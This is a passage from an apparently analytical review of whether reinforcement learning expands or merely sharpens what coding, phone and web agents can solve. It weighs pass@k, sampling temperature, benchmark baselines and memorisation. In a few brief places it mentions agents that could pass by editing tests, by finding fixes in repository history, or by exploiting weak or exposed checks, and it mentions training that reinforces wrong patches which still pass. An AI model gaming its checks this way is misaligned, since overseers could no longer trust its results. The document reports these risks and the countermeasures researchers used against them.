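Zhu and colleagues call Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models, but both had already undergone extensive post-training. Alibaba releases the pretrained versions separately, with "Base" in their names. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the small models learned from two much larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The larger models' reinforcement learning had included complete multi-turn interactions with tools in real environments.

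The experiments therefore measure what more multi-turn training adds to models that had already learned from the products of such training. This makes the gains more impressive in one way, because the starting models should have known how to call tools and read the replies. But the experiments don't show how far multi-turn training takes a model beyond its pretrained base, which might solve some of the newly solved tasks if given worked examples and enough attempts.

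The gains probably go beyond recovering tasks that the model could no longer solve after earlier imitation training. In Alibaba's tests, the imitation stage raised pass@64 on both AIME sets, though by only one question each.

The sampling settings are a more serious concern. All the tests use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, close to Alibaba's settings for Qwen3 when it reasons at length. As explained earlier, such settings can limit what a model achieves over many attempts. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four models, including Qwen3-8B, solved single-response problems at 16 or more temperatures. The best temperature changed with the number of attempts. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best mixture of temperatures for at least some numbers of attempts, and adjusting a single temperature to the number of attempts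 recovered much of the difference.

A 10% shortfall would not by itself close the gaps in these environments. On DeepCoder-MT with eight attempts, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solves 22% more problems than the starting model. But both models were sampled at the same settings, and a fair test would find the best temperature for each.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, made a similar comparison for single-turn training. Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the 2025 AIME questions with 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6, and 73.3% with 1,024 attempts at each of a dozen temperatures. Increasing the attempts at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 also produced additional correct answers, but a check of the reasoning found that these were guesses.

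They then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B stayed slightly behind however many samples it got. With 128 attempts at each of a range of temperatures, each model left three of the 30 questions unsolved, and two of those were the same for both. Testing at only one temperature would have made it look as if reinforcement learning had slightly expanded what the model could solve.

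The result may not fully apply to agents. A high temperature makes odd choices more common, and a single one may ruin an attempt in a 50-turn terminal session. The starting model might do best with a higher temperature for its reasoning and a lower one for its commands. The most useful tasks for testing this would be those that the trained model solved and the starting model failed in all 128 attempts.

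## Agents trained to explore by strategy

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple (2026) split the temperature in a similar way, but during training. Their agents wrote a strategy before each action, and the strategy was sampled at a higher temperature than the action. The researchers gave the starting model 2,048 attempts at each of a set of hard programming problems, 16 times as many as Zhu and colleagues allowed. It solved 69% of the problems at least once, while the trained agent succeeded in 73% of single attempts. This appears to be the clearest case of expansion so far, but another count in the paper conflicts with the 69%, and training gave the agent feedback that the starting model never had.

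### Varied actions with the same result

When every attempt at a task fails, GRPO learns nothing from it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. The model never earned a reward on it with any of four training methods, although two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps and were run for about five times as long as the others. In a setting where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, it learned the task with every method.

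A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, but Szot and colleagues argue that the variety often doesn't change what happens. In one of their phone tasks, the agent must create a note whose filename ends in .txt, which requires opening a separate dropdown menu to set the ending. When they sampled 16 actions from the same screen in the ordinary way, the taps landed on slightly different points of the filename. With varied strategies, the taps spread around the dialogue box, and some hit the menu.

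### Strategies, temperatures and reflection

The new method, strategy-guided exploration, prompts the agent during training to write a strategy first and then an action that follows it. For a programming problem, the strategy might be to binary search for the answer, with a faster way of counting at each step. The strategy is sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and everything after it at 0.7, except in the household environment, where the temperatures are 1.0 and 0.6.

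The training program also stores recent strategies, sorted by whether the attempt succeeded. A quarter of the time, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task, along with any error messages or failed tests. In most environments, the agent must then explain what went wrong and write a better strategy. Less often, except in tool calling, the prompt includes a strategy that succeeded, and the agent must write a new one inspired by it.

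In one example, two people stand in different buildings and can only move right, to a taller building. The agent has to find the leftmost building where they can meet. Its failed strategy looked only at buildings to the right of both people, so it missed the case where one person can move to the other's building. After seeing this strategy, the agent wrote one that covered that case.

GRPO then updates the model as usual. All the methods compared use the strategy prompt, so the new method differs from the GRPO baseline only in its mixed temperatures and reflection. Szot and colleagues evaluate the trained agent without reflection, so it must apply anything it learned from those hints without seeing them in the prompt.

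### Results in four environments

Szot and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment:

| Environment | What the agent does | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | taps, swipes and types on a phone, working from screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| AppWorld | writes code that calls functions in nine simulated apps, for up to 16 steps | Qwen3-8B |
| Coding | submits a Python program, reads any errors or failed tests, and submits another | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
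| Language Rearrangement | moves objects around a simulated home that it perceives through text | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |

They ran each method with three random seeds. On the training tasks, the new method had the highest final success rate in every environment, beating the next best method by a relative 27% on average. They call the spread between runs a standard error in the text but a standard deviation in the caption. For three runs, the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error.

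They measured the starting model's ceiling by doubling the number of attempts until the score stopped rising. The new method's single-attempt success rate exceeded this ceiling in coding and household rearrangement, by an average of 11% in relative terms, while no baseline's did in any environment. They give exact figures only for coding, where the new method scored 73% against a ceiling of 69%, a relative lead of about 6%. For the two leads to average 11%, the one in household rearrangement must be about 16%.

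In the phone and tool-calling environments, the new method's single-attempt success rate stayed below the ceiling, but its pass@k rose above it with enough attempts. This is weaker evidence because they had only 26 and 36 training tasks, so solving one more task raises the score by about 4 and 3 points, respectively. With so few tasks, a starting model can also easily solve nothing new when its attempts are doubled once, yet solve another task with further attempts.

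### Why 73% implies newly solved problems

An agent's average success rate cannot be higher than the share of problems it can solve at all, so an agent that averages 73% must be able to solve at least 73% of the problems. The starting model solved 69%, so the trained agent must solve at least 4% of the 606 training problems, or about 24, that the starting model did not. Allowing for rounding lowers this minimum to about 18. The true number is higher if the agent sometimes fails on problems it can solve, or no longer solves some that the starting model did.

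These problems would also be much harder for the starting model to solve by sampling than the search agent's five. As calculated earlier, a model that fails a problem 2,048 times has a success rate below about 0.15% on it. The starting model's score had levelled off too. Even if the last doubling of attempts added half a point that rounding hid, the model would need eight more doublings with the same gain, or about half a million attempts per problem, to reach 73%.

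The best baseline reached 64%. It could have solved something new even at that score, but the GRPO-trained model's pass@k at large k closely matched the starting model's maximum, so ordinary GRPO mostly sharpened the model here. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found a lead on multi-turn programming that lasted up to 128 attempts. They allowed ten programs per attempt instead of two, which gives training more to improve. Their lead might also have disappeared with 2,048 attempts.

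### A conflicting count

For a later analysis, Szot and colleagues selected the 144 hard coding problems that Qwen3-4B failed in all 256 attempts. If they started from the same 606 problems, the model solved the other 462, or 76%, within 256 attempts. That is more than the share reported for 2,048 attempts, and more than the trained agent's 73%.

The selection may have used a different version of the model or different settings. For example, the coding runs had Qwen3's long reasoning switched off to save tokens, and the selection may have left it on. If the settings differed, the change raised the starting model's score by at least 7 points, which is more than the trained agent's lead. The minimum of 4% newly solved problems would then hold only for the settings behind the 69%.

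Response length could be one of those settings. During training, the strategy, reasoning and program together had to fit within 2,048 tokens. If the starting model had the same limit, it may have run out of space on some hard problems. An agent that learned to write more briefly would then appear to have learned to solve them.

### The ceiling comes from training problems

Szot and colleagues measured both the 69% and the 73% on problems used in training. Each update used 1,024 attempts, so 1,000 updates gave the agent about 1,700 attempts at each of the 606 problems. Training was therefore itself a search, with almost as many attempts per problem as the starting model's 2,048. More attempts alone do not explain the result, because training with GRPO used just as many per update and did not get past the ceiling.

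With that much practice, the agent may have learned solutions to particular problems without becoming much better at programming. It may also have recalled solutions it saw in pretraining. The problems come from LeetCode, a popular programming practice site with many published solutions, and the older problems are in the training set. Learning or recalling specific solutions would count as expansion but wouldn't help much with new tasks.

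Some newly solved problems may also have wrong solutions. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), who assembled the problems in *LeetCodeDataset*, used a language model to help write an average of more than 100 tests for each. They warn that programs with logical errors can still pass. The starting model's solutions carry the same risk, but training rewards any program that passes and makes the model more likely to write it again. Submitting the new solutions to LeetCode's own checker would show how many are correct.

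### Feedback carried between attempts

Within each attempt, the starting and trained models both see which tests their first program failed and can submit a second. The starting model's 2,048 attempts can include up to 4,096 programs, but no information carries over between them. In the two-buildings example, it could miss the same case in every attempt, while a failed test in the reflection prompt can show the agent in training what it missed.

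The 73% is still a fair measure of expansion, because the trained agent gets no reflection prompts in evaluation. But the starting model might have been able to solve the same problems without any training if given the same feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave Qwen3-8B nine very hard programming questions, each of which the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 independent attempts. The table shows how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

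| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 41.5% |
| Feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, no training | 35.6% |
| Training on the feedback after each batch of attempts | 53.2% |

The model solved one question only with training, first succeeding after 321 attempts. Putting feedback in the prompt was therefore no substitute for training on it, which supports Szot and colleagues. But this evidence comes from only nine questions, and the prompts contained a long history of feedback that eventually exceeded the model's context limit, whereas the reflection prompts in strategy-guided exploration include only one earlier attempt.

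Other experiments suggest that an untrained model can benefit from feedback if it gets the right amount. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents six attempts at web tasks. In four of six settings, agents that wrote reflections on their failures did better than agents that simply tried again, but in the other two they did worse. In the ALFWorld household game, an agent using GPT-4o-mini solved 74.6% of tasks within six attempts without reflections and 76.1% when it always saw them. It solved 81.3% when each later attempt had a 25% chance of leaving them out. Mixing fresh and guided attempts, as strategy-guided exploration also does, may therefore solve more tasks than using either alone.

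The feedback may not need to match the mistake. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested a model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. Starting from 252 failed attempts, the model succeeded within five plain retries in 68.3% of cases. Short instructions chosen to fit the failure raised this to 85.3%, and instructions chosen for a different failure raised it to 86.1%. The improvement seems to have come from general advice about the task. A developer could put such advice in the starting model's prompt from the first attempt, which might increase what that model can reach by sampling.

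*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 500 single-turn mathematics problems that it had already failed four times. In four more tries, the model solved 18.8% of the problems when shown its own failed attempts, and none when told only that its answer was wrong. The second result is a poor baseline, because four fresh attempts at each problem would normally solve at least a few of the 500.

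A fair test of Szot and colleagues' result would give the starting model 2,048 attempts at the same 606 problems, with the same mixed temperatures and the same chance of seeing an earlier failed strategy. The temperatures alone might make a difference, since in coding, mixing temperatures raised the untrained model's pass@16 while lowering its single-attempt success. If the starting model still solved only 69%, the case that training expands what the model can solve would be much stronger.

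Training on feedback can also start without any successes. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on its own explanations of its attempts. Its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29% on two software tasks that it had failed 64 times. But 64 failures are too few to show that the model could not have solved the tasks before training.

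### What each part contributes

Szot and colleagues tested the parts of their method by training Qwen3-8B on the 144 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 256 times. Mixing high and low temperatures within a response worked better than using either one throughout. Removing reflection on failed strategies hurt performance more than removing reflection on successful ones. Feedback from failures therefore seems to be an important part of the gain, so the missing comparison with an untrained model matters more.

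The larger model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, since they were chosen based on the smaller model's failures. The experiment therefore shows which parts help on hard problems, but not whether they let the model solve problems it could not solve before.

During training, strategy-guided exploration also produced more distinct outcomes per coding problem than GRPO, and produced them sooner. Szot and colleagues counted two programs as distinct only if they failed different sets of tests, which ignores superficial changes to the code.

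It helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but barely helped one with 600 million, which stayed close to 0% with either method. These results, from one run per model size, suggest that the starting model must already be able to generate useful strategies and carry them out.

### Scores on unseen tasks

The table shows single-attempt success rates on tasks not used in training, in percent, with standard errors across the three training runs.

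| Environment | Starting model | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5 | 22.0 ± 0.3 | 29.2 ± 0.7 |
| AndroidWorld | 16.7 | 21.9 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.3 |
| Language Rearrangement | 42.6 | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 0.6 |
| AppWorld | 47.8 | 49.3 ± 5.0 | 66.6 ± 2.9 |

The new method beats GRPO by 7 to 17 points, so memorised solutions to the training tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The standard errors reflect differences between training runs, but not the choice of test tasks. AndroidWorld, for example, has only 30 test tasks, so the lead of about 15 points there is a difference of four or five tasks.

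In coding, the gap between 73% on training problems and 29.2% on unseen ones suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the training problems. The test result comes from 1,000 updates and the training result from a longer run, but the difference in training length is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The test set doesn't seem to be harder, either. Szot and colleagues describe all 606 training problems and 228 test problems as hard, but Xia and colleagues count only 686 hard problems in the whole dataset, so at least 148 of the 834 must be easier. Most of those are probably in the test set, which Xia and colleagues built from problems of every difficulty.

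The unseen tasks would also be the best place to test for expansion, because the agent could not have learned their solutions during training. The rise in single-attempt success from 13.5% to 29.2% is equally compatible with expansion and sharpening. Telling the two apart would take 2,048 attempts by the starting model at each of the 228 test problems. That is about 467,000 attempts, fewer than half the number made in the first 1,000 training updates.

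## Coding agents working in software repositories

The LeetCode problems each required a single program, but commercial coding agents work in whole repositories. The agent gets a description of a bug or a missing feature, looks through the code, edits files, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for this work, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An attempt often takes dozens of steps and sometimes more than a hundred, so repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Many developers report only single-attempt success. Those who report repeated attempts usually stop between 4 and 32, far short of the 2,048 in the LeetCode experiment.

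### Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trained its Composer 2 model to work in that editor. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) plots the model's average score over attempts and its best-of-K score, which is the score of the best of K attempts. Both rise throughout reinforcement learning, and the team concludes that training is doing more than reweighting solutions the model already had. Rush's summary on Cursor's website, *A technical report on Composer 2*, likewise suggests that the model is "learning new solution paths rather than just concentrating on known ones".

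The report's text gives neither K nor the size of the gains. At small K, sharpening alone raises both scores, as it did in Yue and colleagues' single-turn models. With eight attempts (K = 8), for example, raising the success rate on a task from 5% to 50% would raise the chance of at least one success from 34% to nearly 100%.

The curves come from held-out tasks and from CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions with the agent. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Cursor also never trained on the same prompt twice. Practice on particular problems therefore doesn't explain the rise, though it is a serious concern with the LeetCode result.

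Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning only after two earlier stages. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code, and briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. In a smaller trial with a Qwen coding model, versions that predicted code better after these two stages later earned higher rewards in identical reinforcement-learning runs, so some of Composer 2's ability probably comes from the extra pretraining. The Composer 2 report gives no score at a large number of attempts for Kimi K2.5 or the fine-tuned model, so it is unknown how many tasks those models could already solve through repeated sampling.

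Comparing the finished model with Kimi K2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. Composer 2 scores 61.3% on CursorBench and Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0%, but that gap reflects every stage of training, as well as familiarity with Cursor's harness, the program that supplies an agent's tools and prompts and runs its turns. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1% in Cursor's harness. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0%, which would leave a gap of only 0.7 points.

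### Ten attempts per issue

In an earlier study, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They also used SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues that grows every month, and kept its May and June tasks out of training. The table shows the success rate at each stage of training, in percent.

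| Model | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@10 | May tasks, pass@10 | June tasks, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 36.6 |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 35.7 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 53.7 |
| After reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 39.0 | 58.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 |

The starting model's main problem was that it often wrote commands in the wrong format. Golubev and colleagues let it attempt each of about 7,200 training tasks ten times, kept the 6,548 successful attempts, and fine-tuned the model on them, leaving out the turns that had caused formatting errors. This raised pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified by 12 points, from 31.0%, without a stronger model as a teacher. The original score was therefore a poor measure of what the starting model could do, and the fine-tuned model is a fairer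 baseline for judging reinforcement learning.

From that baseline, the two stages of reinforcement learning added 18.5 points to pass@1 and 15.4 points to pass@10, a net gain of 77 issues solved within ten attempts. The lead shrank only slightly with the extra attempts. But ten failures on an issue are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so the fine-tuned model may have been able to solve many of the newly solved issues with more attempts. Its score rose by nearly seven points with each doubling of attempts between one and ten. At that pace, it would match the final model's pass@10 of 58.4% after about 50 attempts, or more if the gains slowed, as they usually do.

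The second stage also doubled the maximum number of turns and raised the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from about 65,000 to 131,000 tokens. The team tested each trained model at the context length of its own stage, so some of the last 3.8-point rise in pass@10 may come from longer attempts, which might have helped the stage 1 model as well. The newer tasks show no further gain. Their percentages imply 40 tasks in May and 41 in June, so the stage 2 model solved one task fewer than the stage 1 model in May and the same number in June.

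Before the second stage, the team removed every training problem that the agent had never solved, since these were probably unsolvable. This saves computing time, but it also removes any solvable problems that the agent couldn't yet solve.

### Training with hints

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, another early study, tried to make hard problems useful for training by giving the agent hints. The agent first attempts each task alone. If it fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a hint with three parts:

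- a plan that explains the steps needed or the crux of the problem;
- feedback on the failed attempt, based on its error messages;
- the files, and usually the functions or lines, that need to change.

The agent tries again with a hint. The prompt for writing hints includes the reference patch, so information from the correct solution can reach the agent. Across 817 training tasks, hints raised the average number of successful attempts from 138 to 165. Da and colleagues paired each successful attempt with a failed one and trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the successful attempt more probable relative to the failed one. They collected the attempts before training, and some came from Claude. The agent gets no hints in testing.

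Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt before training and 22.4% after training with hints. A version trained without the hinted attempts solved 19.8%. With 32 attempts, the model trained with hints solved 38.4% and the other solved 34.2%. Da and colleagues take the growth in the lead, from 2.6 points to 4.2, as a sign that the model trained with hints produces more varied and accurate patches. As a share of the other model's score, however, the lead is about the same, at 13% with one attempt and 12% with 32.

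This comparison is between two trained models, so it measures the value of the hints but doesn't test whether either model exceeded what the starting model could reach by sampling. The hints also added knowledge from a stronger model and from the answer, much as the teacher did in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The agent was also barely interactive, because it used a simplified version of Agentless, a fixed procedure in which the model locates the code to change and then writes a patch. Golubev and colleagues' agent, by contrast, chose its own commands and read their output throughout an attempt.

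### Attempts that look in different places

A more recent study separates finding a correct patch from recognising one. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. They first fine-tuned it on its own attempts, giving more weight to those that explored several places in the code.

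In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote a patch and a test for it. The training program made faulty variants of the patch and rewarded the model when the test caught them. A correct patch always earned more than an incorrect one, but two incorrect patches could still earn different rewards. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every patch fails, though mainly about testing.

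Pass@8 rose from 46.7% before training to 51.1% after fine-tuning and 60.7% after reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose from 31.9% to 35.2% and then 43.0%. Reinforcement learning added 7.8 points with one attempt and 9.6 points (26 more issues) with eight. Eight attempts are too few to show whether the lead over the fine-tuned model would hold with more attempts. The two measures also reflect different sampling settings, because the first attempt always used the most probable tokens and the other seven used a temperature of 0.7. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success from 15.7% to 20.2%.

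Mohsin and colleagues also ran the untrained model with eight different preambles, each prescribing a different approach to the problem. Together these runs solved 305 of all 500 issues, or 61.0%, about the same share as the fully trained model solved in eight attempts at the 270 test issues. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of issues differ. Still, changing the instructions seems to have helped about as much as the whole training process, and repeating one prompt eight times clearly understates how many issues the untrained model can solve.

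The benefit of training is clearer when the agent has to choose which patch to submit. Pass@8 counts an issue as solved if any of the eight patches is correct. When the untrained model used its own tests to choose among its eight patches, it chose a correct one on 33.5% of issues, barely more than the 31.9% it solved with one attempt. The fully trained model chose correctly on 50.5%. For someone without hidden tests to identify a correct patch, sampling the untrained model more often did not make up for the lack of training, even when one of the samples was correct.

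On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tasks require adding substantial new features, the model did not fully solve any task before or after training, though it passed more of the tests after training.

Training on single responses had a much smaller effect on an agent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on patches written in one response, with another language model as the judge. After this training, average success on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, a multi-turn harness, rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and pass@4 rose from 64.2% to 65.0%, a gain of only four issues.

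### What a higher success rate can establish

A model's single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to what it can reach with more attempts. In tests by Golubev and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 22.8% of SWE-bench Verified per attempt, 16 points less than their final agent, but each solved 58.4% when given ten attempts.

A trained agent's success rate can prove that training expanded what the model can solve if it exceeds the share of tasks the starting model solves in many attempts, as in the LeetCode experiment. Golubev and colleagues' final agent solved 39.0% of tasks in one attempt, which is more than the original Qwen model solved in ten (31.0%) but less than the fine-tuned model solved in ten (43.0%).

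Self-play is the method most like the training of Go programs, which Yue and colleagues contrasted with language models. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both create and repair bugs. To create a bug, the model breaks working code in a real repository and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. To repair the bug, the model gets the reverse of those test changes as a specification and must make all the tests pass. The reward for creating a bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, or −0.8 if all or none succeed. The reward is therefore highest for bugs the model can fix only occasionally. Some failed repairs become the starting point for further bugs.

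Wei and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, using a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, more than training on issues and tests that people had written or selected. A model can therefore improve at repairing software without human-written tasks. But they made only one attempt per issue, so the gain could be entirely sharpening, in which the model becomes more reliable at producing fixes it could already reach by sampling. The reward was higher for bugs that the model already fixed occasionally, where sharpening can help most, though rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well.

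When training has several stages, the choice of baseline matters as much as the number of attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning, so a gain over the original models would reflect both stages. Its reinforcement learning then uses four attempts per problem in each training batch. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all four attempts fail 81% of the time, which leaves little chance to learn from the hardest problems.

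Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains over Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition says its own training added five to six points on many benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 37.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 81.5 |
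| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 7.6 |

These figures show that the earlier training had not exhausted what reinforcement learning could add. They don't show that Kimi K3 had reached a limit that SWE-2 then exceeded. A model that succeeds on 21.5% of attempts may solve far more than 21.5% of tasks at least occasionally, so even after a long run, more training could raise its score substantially by making those successes more frequent.

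SWE-1.7, in the last column, is Cognition's previous model, built on a much smaller starting model. On DeepSWE, SWE-2 scores 35 points higher than SWE-1.7, but its starting model, Kimi K3, already scored 31 points higher before Cognition trained it. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore came from changing the starting model. Kimi K3's score includes Moonshot's reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning in general.

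### Near misses and zero scores

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (October 2026) examined failed attempts as well as success rates in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward for each attempt was the share of required checks it passed, or zero if the tests caught any damage to existing behaviour. Scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, including DeepSWE, where the score went from 31.0% to 43.4%.

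Before training, most failed attempts on DeepSWE were nearly correct, with the median one passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the starting model built nearly everything but failed 16 of 137 tests because it defined two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them in the right place and passed. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish its work rather than gaining new programming knowledge.

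Such near misses suggest that the starting model would have solved many of these tasks with more attempts. If a task had 20 requirements and the model met each one independently 95% of the time, it would complete the task in 36% of attempts. Raising the rate for each requirement to 98% would raise the completion rate to 67%. The starting model's score also varied between runs without any training. The public leaderboard gives 31.0%, while Mehta and colleagues' own run gave 26.5%, a difference of five tasks.

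On Terminal-Bench 4, the starting model solved none of the 66 tasks and the trained model solved five. This looks more like expansion, but each model had only one attempt per task. If the starting model had a 2% success rate on every task, it would score zero 26% of the time, yet it would solve about 73% of the tasks given 64 attempts at each. Running the starting model repeatedly on the five tasks the trained model solved would be informative and take little compute.

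The harness can change a score by as much as training does. In *Tmax*, before reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.4% on an easier version of Terminal-Bench in the project's own harness and 29.0% in OpenHands. Training raised these scores to 65.6% and 42.7%. It also raised scores in two other harnesses, so the model learned more than how to work in one harness. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the same recipe raised the score on the full Terminal-Bench 2.1 only from 43.6% to 43.9%. *Tmax* reports averages over three trials and no pass@k for its models before and after training.

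Attempt length is another possible confounder. In *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains agents on tasks derived from existing code, success on validation tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7% while attempts grew longer. If a starting model tends to stop early, prompting it to keep checking its work might close part of a gap like this. Longer attempts can't explain every gain, though, because Mehta and colleagues' trained model took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE, compared with 150 for the starting model.

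A change in the sampling software can raise an agent's score even when the model has learned nothing new. Midway through Golubev and colleagues' training run, a software upgrade switched on filters that discard improbable tokens. Test scores improved at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training on attempts generated with the filters on.

### Memorised fixes

SWE-bench issues come from public projects, so their fixes may be in a model's pretraining data. The Composer 2 report notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce reference patches from memory.

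Memorisation can bias a count of newly solved tasks in either direction. If the starting model recalls a patch once in 500 attempts, it will usually fail that issue when given ten or even a hundred attempts. Training that makes recall more frequent would then seem to have taught the agent to solve the issue. But if the starting model recalls many patches easily, it already solves those issues, and the benchmark has fewer left on which to detect a real expansion in what the agent can solve.

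Recalled patches are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Golubev and colleagues' model also improved on newer tasks. From the fine-tuned model to the final one, pass@1 rose by 12.5 points on the May tasks and 10.7 on the June tasks, compared with 18.5 on SWE-bench Verified. With ten attempts per task, the fine-tuned model solved 36 of the 81 newer tasks and the final model solved 43. Recalled patches might explain why the pass@1 gain was larger on the older benchmark, but so might differences between the tasks, or chance.

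Even an agent that doesn't remember a fix may find it in the repository's version history, so Wei and colleagues deleted the history before each repair attempt. They also restored the original test files before grading, since an agent could otherwise pass by changing the tests.

### Weak tests

The tests may accept wrong patches. Mohsin and colleagues note that their scores measure whether a patch passes the benchmark's tests, not whether it is a correct repair. Repeated sampling makes this problem worse. If 1% of a model's attempts at an issue produce a wrong patch that passes, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one. This inflates the starting model's score at large k, which can hide an expansion in the issues the model can solve after training.

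Weak tests in training have the opposite effect on the comparison. They reinforce wrong patches that pass, as could happen with the LeetCode problems, and if the benchmark's tests have the same weakness, the trained agent will seem to solve new tasks.

Such flaws can be common in generated training tasks. In *Tmax*, a language model reviewed 14,601 tasks and classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Another 10.9% left the answer or the tests where the agent could find them, and only 7.7% had no apparent problem. The project repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on the easier Terminal-Bench after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the original set. Cognition likewise used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in its checks during training.

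## Web and business-software agents

Some of the largest gains from agent training are on websites and office software. One model with 8 billion parameters completed 8.5% of a set of web tasks before training and 44.8% afterwards. But most of these results come from a single attempt per task, and the training usually begins with imitation, so a jump like this doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added or what the starting model could have done with more attempts. Unlike most, Microsoft's ThinkingBox experiment used 20 attempts per task before and after training. Average success rose by nine points, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell slightly.

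### Imitation before reinforcement learning

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the increase to 44.8%. Its agents worked in WebArena, a set of realistic websites that researchers can host themselves, including a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop and a map. The agent reads a page's HTML and replies with an action, such as a click. When it finishes, fixed rules check the result and give a reward of 1 or 0. The team trained the agents with reinforcement learning on 647 WebArena tasks and tested them on the 165 separate tasks of WebArena-Lite, a version checked by people.

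Before that, the models imitated 9,460 demonstrations. The table shows single-attempt success, in percent.

| Stage | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| After imitation | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 44.8 |

Imitation accounted for half of Qwen's total gain and a third of Llama's. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of tasks solved by 23 for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

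An earlier system, WebRL (Qi and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4 write new training tasks and used a separately trained model to judge the agent's attempts. In Wei, Yao and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scores 4.8% with a plain prompt, 20.6% after imitation and 42.4% after WebRL. WebAgent-R1 leads WebRL by only four tasks in this comparison.

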